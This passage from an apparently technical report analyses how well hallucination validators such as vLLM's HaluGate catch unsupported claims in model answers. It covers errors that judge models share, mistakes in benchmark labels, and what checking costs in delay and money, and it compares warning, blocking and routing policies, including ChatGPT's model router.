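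The longer validator can also stop at an earlier layer to save time, which affects how much it catches. On a separate validation set, its F1 for whole answers was 95.5% with all 22 layers, 92.8% with 16 and 48.2% with 6.

Some problems with long texts remain even with a larger context window. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that checking a claim against the full text in one pass can overwhelm the judge and hide subtle contradictions, while checking small parts can miss evidence elsewhere. Some detectors cannot handle long inputs at all. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), detectors that use a model's attention (its internal weighting of different parts of the text) could not process 14–22% of the responses in a long-document benchmark.

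### What HaluGate's detector misses

A detector may miss an error even when the evidence is short, correct and available. HaluGate's token labeller, used alone, has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinated tokens, and about a third of its flags are wrong.

The explainer examines only flagged text, so it can raise precision by removing false alarms but cannot catch these missed claims. It can also remove correct flags, which lowers recall.

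The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 words, 100 of them unsupported, and an explainer assumed to remove 90% of false alarms and 5% of correct flags. The last row uses a lower detection threshold, at which the detector is assumed to flag 80 unsupported words and 150 supported ones before the explainer removes any.

| Set-up | Unsupported words flagged | Supported words flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
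|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 53 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Detector and explainer | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Detector and a perfect explainer | 53 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| More sensitive detector and explainer | 76 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Even a perfect explainer could raise the F1 only to 0.69, because 47 of the unsupported words never reach it. A more sensitive detector could do better, because the explainer would remove many of the extra false alarms. vLLM describes the detector as the part that provides recall, but the default threshold of 0.8 lowers recall by suppressing the detector's less certain flags. vLLM gives no combined score for the two models, so an operator would have to measure their combined performance.

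Validators are better at deciding whether an answer contains an error than at finding the unsupported words. On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the unsupported words, the long-document validator had an F1 of 0.77 for whole answers but 0.53 for tokens. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a much larger detector, based on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on the same benchmark. It flagged 740 of the 943 answers with hallucinations, a recall of 78.5%, and left the other 203 unrepaired. Of its flags, 80.8% were correct. Whole-answer scores also leave out some misses, because an answer with five unsupported claims counts as caught if the detector finds any one of them.

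### Errors that models share

A validator that relies on a language model's own knowledge may hold the same false belief as the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They express this rate as

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.3, the share would be 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%. The second model would then miss 44% of the false claims that the first one accepts, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

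By the same formula, choosing a second model whose errors are less similar to the first's, so that the correlation falls to 0.2, would lower the rate from 8.8% to 7.2%. Choosing a more accurate second model, which accepts only 10% of false claims, would lower it more, from 8.8% to 5.6%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They compared the models' written verdicts with probes that read their activations, after adjusting for their tendency to answer "yes". In the written verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

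Pairing models from different families barely changed the share of false claims that both accepted. With one kind of probe, that share fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The tests used fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues say errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another has written.

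A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each of two models a statement and its opposite in separate requests, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In a made-up example with 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those. The test finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because a model that accepts only the false statement doesn't contradict itself. So shared errors can be common even when the test finds few contradictions.

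An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found similar patterns in multiple-choice tests. It compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also distort evaluation, because a judge model that shares a wrong answer marks it as correct. The judges in the study systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

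Models can still be wrong on the same items when they are given evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models on natural language inference, the same kind of comparison between two texts that HaluGate's explainer makes. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

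Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

*n*eff = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

With *k* = 9 judges and an average correlation *φ* of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

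These items were harder than usual because Kohli included equal numbers with high and low human disagreement. About half of the errors on items that every model got wrong were reports of a contradiction where most people had chosen another label. A validator that made this error would raise a false alarm or give too severe a warning, rather than miss an unsupported claim.

Panels of judges help in some cases. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used a panel of 21 judge configurations. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a second family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

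A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and the overlap persisted with more expensive models from each vendor. A company that wants fewer misses should therefore seek better evidence and a more accurate validator before a larger panel.

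### False and outdated evidence

A claim can match its evidence and still be false, for example if the landmark database holds the wrong dates. An independent search might find a better source, or it might return another copy of the same mistake.

Outdated pages cause similar problems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that a difference in date between a claim and the web evidence can significantly affect the verdict. If a company has replaced its chief executive, a validator that retrieves last year's profile would pass an answer that names the old one and might flag an answer that names the new one. Recording each source's date would help with facts that change, but not with sources that were wrong when they were written.

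### Errors in the benchmarks

Measurements of these misses depend on human labels, which are sometimes wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content in news summaries from two benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the benchmark label did not all agree.

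| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the benchmark | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed summaries reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Both models disagreed with the label | 21 | 63 |
| Reviewers sided with the models in those cases | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| When both models reported a hallucination | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| When neither model reported one | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

The original labels had apparently missed hallucinations, so a validator would have scored lower for finding them. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

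Those gains are probably overstated. The reviewers, who were two of the paper's authors, could read the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five labels (the original, both models' and both reviewers') settled the case. If the two models agreed, one reviewer's support was enough to give their label a majority. Atasoy and colleagues also did not review any summary on which the original label and both models agreed. If all three had missed a hallucination in a summary, that summary stayed in the benchmark labelled as correct.

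Labels can also err in the other direction, marking supported claims as unsupported. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from their 14 benchmarks and found that 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Before these corrections, the two labels were about equally common. Afterwards, 897 examples counted as supported and only 693 as unsupported, so many of the "unsupported" labels had been wrong or doubtful. A validator that correctly accepted a mislabelled claim would have appeared to miss an error.

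The corrections also changed the rankings of the nine models. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model built to check claims, fell from second to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. But Seo and colleagues also chose which examples to inspect by looking for disagreement between models and labels, so they would have missed errors that the models and labels shared.

A benchmark can also be too easy. Chen and colleagues tested five detectors on four benchmarks that supply evidence. On HaluEval, where a model was told to write the false answers, every detector had an F1 above 0.8 and one reached 0.996. On benchmarks with naturally occurring errors, every detector scored below 0.7. Even these scores may be too high for two of the detectors, because Chen and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise F1. The long-document validator's recall of 0.55 was measured on planted errors,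 so it might be lower on errors that a model makes unprompted.

RAGTruth has natural errors, but they come from six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that hallucinations in RAGTruth are much more common when a model writes text from structured data than in its other tasks. A detector could therefore score higher by recognising the type of task. Of the 916 answers that Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector flagged, 578 came from the structured-data task. A company should check the detector's scores separately for each task, although these figures do not prove that it used this shortcut.

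Experts find it even harder to label claims correctly in long research reports. *DeepFact* (2026) argues against treating a single round of expert labels as final, because checking one claim can require evidence from many papers and few people have the expertise to do it.

A company can better estimate what its validator misses by having people label a random sample of answers from its own traffic without seeing the validator's verdicts. The sample must include answers the validator passed, since those contain the errors it missed. Two people should label each answer independently, because even HalluHard's trained annotators disagreed on about one claim in thirteen.

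## What routing and checking cost in delay, money and lost answers

A validator that misses half the errors can still be worth running if it is cheap and rarely interferes with correct answers. HaluGate is meant to be cheap, and its classifiers run on CPUs instead of the GPUs that large models need.

### HaluGate's delay

vLLM measured each component separately:

| Component | P50 | P99 |
|---|---|---|
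| Gate | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extracting the tool result | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Explainer, per flagged span | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

Half of requests take no longer than the P50 figure, and 99 in 100 take no longer than the P99 figure. Each total is the sum of the rows above it. Adding P99 figures usually overstates the overall P99, because a request that is slow in one component is often not slow in the others. The overstatement is small if long inputs slow all the components together.

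The totals also assume one flagged span. The Eiffel Tower answer has two, "1950" and "500 meters". If the explainer handled spans one after the other, that answer would take about 94 ms, and an answer with ten flagged spans would take about 238 ms.

Detection takes longer when the evidence is long. vLLM reports about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms for 16,000. If the time grows linearly, detection takes 45 ms plus 20 ms for every 1,000 tokens, so the 45 ms in the table fits a very short context, such as the landmark record. With 16,000 tokens and one flagged span, the total would be about 396 ms. ModernBERT can read at most 8,192 tokens at once, according to vLLM Semantic Router, so the 16,000-token figure must come from a modified model or from several passes.

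All of these delays are short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds it takes to write an answer, according to vLLM. Even 396 ms is only about 8% of five seconds.

### The claimed saving of 72.2%

The gate lets HaluGate skip the detector for requests that aren't factual, about 35% of the total. vLLM says this achieves a 72.2% efficiency gain but shows no calculation. If every check takes the same time, skipping 35% of them can't save more than 35%, and the gate itself takes time on every request. With *s* as the share of requests skipped, *g* as the gate's time and *d* as the time to check one answer,

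saving = *s* − *g* ÷ *d*

| Evidence | Time to check each answer | Average time with the gate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 64 ms | 54 ms | 16% |
| 4,000 tokens | 144 ms | 106 ms | 27% |
| 16,000 tokens | 384 ms | 262 ms | 32% |

A saving of 72.2% would require checks on non-factual requests to take nearly five times as long as checks on factual ones. That is unlikely, because few people attach long documents to non-factual requests, such as a request for a poem.

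The figure might instead include factual requests that come without a tool result. If 57% of factual requests had none, the detector would run on 27.8% of all requests, a reduction of 72.2%. But the software can detect a missing tool result without a classifier. The gate saves time only on non-factual requests that come with a tool result, so its real saving may be well below 35%. The better reason for the gate, also given by vLLM, is that it stops the detector from flagging lines of a poem as unsupported.

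### Faster and slower validators

A probe that reads the answering model's activations is the quickest kind of check, because the model has already computed them. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Llama 2 7B took an average of 4.33 seconds to write an answer, and the probes added 1 to 7 ms.

Slower methods are not always more accurate. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares methods that read a model's activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit misconceptions. The fastest method took 2 ms and had an AUROC of 0.615. The most accurate, SAPLMA, took 111 ms and scored 0.751. The slowest took 3.4 seconds and scored 0.545, barely better than chance.

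For closed models, a company can have a separate open model read the finished answer and use that model's activations instead. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), this took 60 to 198 ms on an A100, a powerful graphics chip, and a token-level detector like HaluGate's took 53 to 81 ms. Running both at once, even on separate chips in the same machine, took 33% longer than the slower one should have taken alone. At that rate, the largest versions would take about 263 ms together, compared with 279 ms one after the other.

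A language model judge takes longer. vLLM estimates 0.5 to 2 seconds for a judge on the company's own hardware and 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-4, at $0.01 to $0.03 per request. It gives no source for these figures. Methods that sample several answers also take seconds per query, according to *Grounding Probes*.

vLLM Semantic Router's TruthLens proposal projects what three levels of service would cost:

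| Action | Added delay | Cost, relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and warn | 15–35 ms | 1 |
| The same model revises its answer | 200–500 ms, or 2–4 times the original delay | 1.5–2.5 |
| Several models check and correct the answer | 1–3 seconds, or 5–10 times the original delay | 3–5 |

The delays given as multiples don't agree with those given in milliseconds. Doubling a five-second response time adds five seconds, not 200 ms. The multiples are more believable, since a model that revises an answer has to write much of it again.

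A validator that searches the web has to wait for a search engine, download pages and have a model read them. If we assume a search takes one second and reading the results takes two, each round takes three seconds. HalluHard's judge can search up to five times per claim, so it could take up to 15 seconds even if it checked every claim in parallel. A check this slow suits research reports and audits better than chat.

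The difference in money is just as large. At 76 ms each, a million HaluGate checks would take one machine about 21 hours. At vLLM's prices, a million GPT-4 judgements would cost $10,000 to $30,000.

Storing answers can reduce both delay and expense. Liu and colleagues describe a cache that returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. The router checks each answer for hallucinations before storing it, so one check can serve many users. But an error that the check misses also reaches everyone who receives the stored answer.

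### Streaming

Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing the text as the model writes it. A validator that needs the whole answer can't run until the model has finished, so the company has to either hold the answer back until it has been checked or correct text that the user may already have read.

HaluGate's check takes less than a tenth of a second, but it can delay the user much longer if the company holds back the whole answer until HaluGate has checked it. If a model shows its first words after one second and finishes after ten, the user waits about nine seconds longer to start reading. vLLM's comparison of the checking time with the time it takes to write an answer doesn't include this delay.

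The gateway described in WSO2's *Stream responses* already holds back replies from one type of tool server, even when the server streams them, so that it can check the complete text.

HaluGate's actions differ in whether they can work with streaming:

| Action | Can the answer stream? |
|---|---|
| Block the answer | No |
| Add a warning header | No, because headers normally travel before the text |
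| Add a warning to the text | Yes, if the warning comes at the end |
| Mark the answer as unverified | Yes, because the router knows this before the answer starts |
| Log the problem | Yes |

A company could check one sentence at a time and release each one once it passes. This keeps the delay short but costs more, because the detector processes the evidence again for every sentence. For a 20-sentence answer with 4,000 tokens of evidence, detection would take 2.5 seconds of computing instead of 0.125. The user may also have read and relied on the first ten sentences before the validator rejects the eleventh.

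Another option is to monitor the tokens as the model produces them. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats this as a problem like those in factory quality control, where an inspector wants to notice quickly that a machine has started to fail without stopping it too often for nothing. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ*)

Here *xₜ* is positive if token *t* looks hallucinated and negative if it looks sound, and the monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold. If hallucinated tokens add 0.5 each on average, a threshold of 3 triggers an alarm after about six tokens. A threshold of 6 produces fewer false alarms but takes about twelve tokens. Since "1950" is only a token or two, the monitor might raise the alarm after the user has read the date, or not at all.

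Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add further findings, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*. A validator can't check the opening sentences against search results that haven't arrived yet.

### ChatGPT's router

The best-known attempt at routing shows how much delay can matter to users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. This automatic choice replaced a list of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

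Many users disliked losing control over which model answered. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for some of them and said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports.

The router did get more people to use reasoning models. Altman said that their use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the Plus plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI nevertheless removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. Several explanations have appeared:

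| Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| To "maximize choice" | OpenAI's release notes |
| Free and Go users prefer the standard chat | OpenAI's statement to the magazine *WIRED*, citing user feedback |
| Slow answers reduced the number of daily users | An unnamed source, reported by The Decoder |
| The fast model costs less to run | Interpretation by The Decoder and by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* |

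The middle two may describe the same behaviour, since people who dislike waiting are likely to use the product less. OpenAI's later decisions support that reading. In January 2026, it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time because "we observed users prefer faster responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

No published figures show how much the cost mattered, but the cost could have been large. If the percentages were shares of requests and a reasoning answer cost ten times as much as a fast one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% would have increased the average cost of a free request by about 50%.

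ChatGPT's router chose a model by how much reasoning a request needed, not by whether it needed facts. A question about a little-known person's birthday needs no reasoning but is easy to get wrong. The router's withdrawal therefore isn't evidence about whether factual routing reduces hallucinations. The router may still have reduced false statements as a side effect, because OpenAI's reasoning models made fewer false claims than its fast ones.

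By vLLM's estimate, 65% of requests are factual, so a factual router would slow down far more requests than ChatGPT's router did if the model with the fewest hallucinations is a slow reasoning model. Routing to that model wouldn't add this delay if it is as fast as the default.

ChatGPT also had a safety router. In September 2025, OpenAI started moving sensitive and emotional conversations to other models, one message at a time, according to the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

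**What ChatGPT does now.** OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching from paid plans too. As of early December 2026:

- Plus and Pro users choose how long the model thinks. OpenAI ended automatic switching for them in September, except for safety.
- Free and Go users get a fast model and can press "Think" for harder questions, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes.
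- Business users can still let ChatGPT add reasoning by itself, which may use up their reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.
- Enterprise and education users choose for themselves unless their organisation has set up specialised medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

ChatGPT may also switch users to another model when they reach a limit on thinking, even in the middle of a factual question.

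OpenAI has also made its default models more accurate. In its internal test on financial, medical and legal requests, GPT-5.6 Luna, then the new default for free users, gave about 62% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The larger Sol gave 68% fewer. Free users got Luna's improvement without a router or the wait for a reasoning model.

### A comparison over 1,000 requests

A worked example can put errors and lost answers on the same scale. It uses these assumptions:

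- Of 1,000 requests, 650 are factual. The default model answers all of them and gets 65 wrong.
- The gate recognises 96% of the factual requests, whether or not the answer turns out to be wrong.
- Every factual answer comes with evidence.
- The validator finds 53% of the wrong answers it checks, and 67% of its flags are correct. These are HaluGate's word-level figures, applied here to whole answers.
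- The alternative model gets 5% of factual questions wrong instead of 10%, but declines another 10%.
- When users see a warning, they disregard the answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

The gate sends about 62 of the 65 wrong answers to the validator, which catches 33. The other 32 wrong answers go uncaught, 3 because the gate doesn't send them to the validator and 29 because the validator misses them. The validator also flags 16 correct answers.

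The table gives the results for the 650 factual requests. As before, a correct answer scores one point, a missing answer scores zero, and a wrong answer scores minus the penalty. An answer a user disregards counts as missing.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 585 | 65 | 0 | 520 | 390 |
| Warn | 575 | 45 | 30 | 530 | 440 |
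| Block | 569 | 32 | 49 | 537 | 473 |
| Route | 554 | 34 | 62 | 520 | 452 |
| Route, then block | 538 | 17 | 94 | 521 | 487 |

Blocking does better than routing here, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, because it leaves slightly fewer errors and loses fewer correct answers. Combining the two removes the most errors but leaves about one in seven factual requests unanswered. The combination is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

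Users in this example treat all warnings alike, so a warning has the same effect as a block that works 60% of the time. Its results therefore fall between those of blocking and doing nothing.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time, with a penalty of 3.

| Change | Warn | Block | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 473 | 452 |
| Only half of factual answers have evidence | 415 | 431 | 452 |
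| The alternative declines 5% instead of 10% | 440 | 473 | 484 |
| Users disregard 80% of flagged wrong answers and 20% of flagged correct ones | 466 | 473 | 452 |

The validator is the part that relies most on evidence. Routing works just as well on answers from memory, so it beats blocking once fewer than about three-quarters of factual answers come with evidence. A service that looks up almost everything should therefore favour blocking, while a general chatbot that often answers from memory may do better with routing.

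Routing is also the better choice if the alternative model declines to answer fewer than about 7% of questions. If it declines 5%, it gives as many correct answers as the default model and about half as many wrong ones.

Warning is the best of the three options when users can tell correct flags from false ones and errors are not very harmful. Under the last row's assumptions, warning is better than blocking if the penalty is below about 2.

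### The cost of false flags

The 67% precision is among the less certain assumptions, because precision falls when errors are rarer. The Llama-based detector described earlier found 78.5% of the faulty answers on RAGTruth with a precision of 80.8%, but it flagged roughly one clean answer in ten. On the 1,000 requests above, it would catch 49 wrong answers and flag about 56 correct ones, a precision of 47%. With a penalty of 1, blocking every flagged answer would score 513, worse than doing nothing.

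What a false flag costs depends on what the company does next. In the main example, the validator raises 49 flags, 16 of them false:

- **Blocking** loses 16 correct answers. At a million requests a day, that is about 16,000.
- **Rewriting** may turn some correct answers into wrong ones. In the cardiology study, a fifth of the correct claims that the checker wrongly rejected were wrong after rewriting. At that rate, the 16 false flags would create about 3 new errors.
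- **Human review** costs time. At a million requests a day and two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 1,600 hours a day, or 200 people working eight hours each. A third of that time would go on correct answers.
- **Retrying** with another model adds 49 requests.

Retrying is much cheaper than routing every factual request. If the alternative model costs twice as much as the default, routing 624 requests to it adds the price of 624 default answers, while retrying 49 adds the price of 98. But routing also helps with the 29 errors that the validator misses. Retrying also makes users whose answers are flagged wait for two models instead of one.
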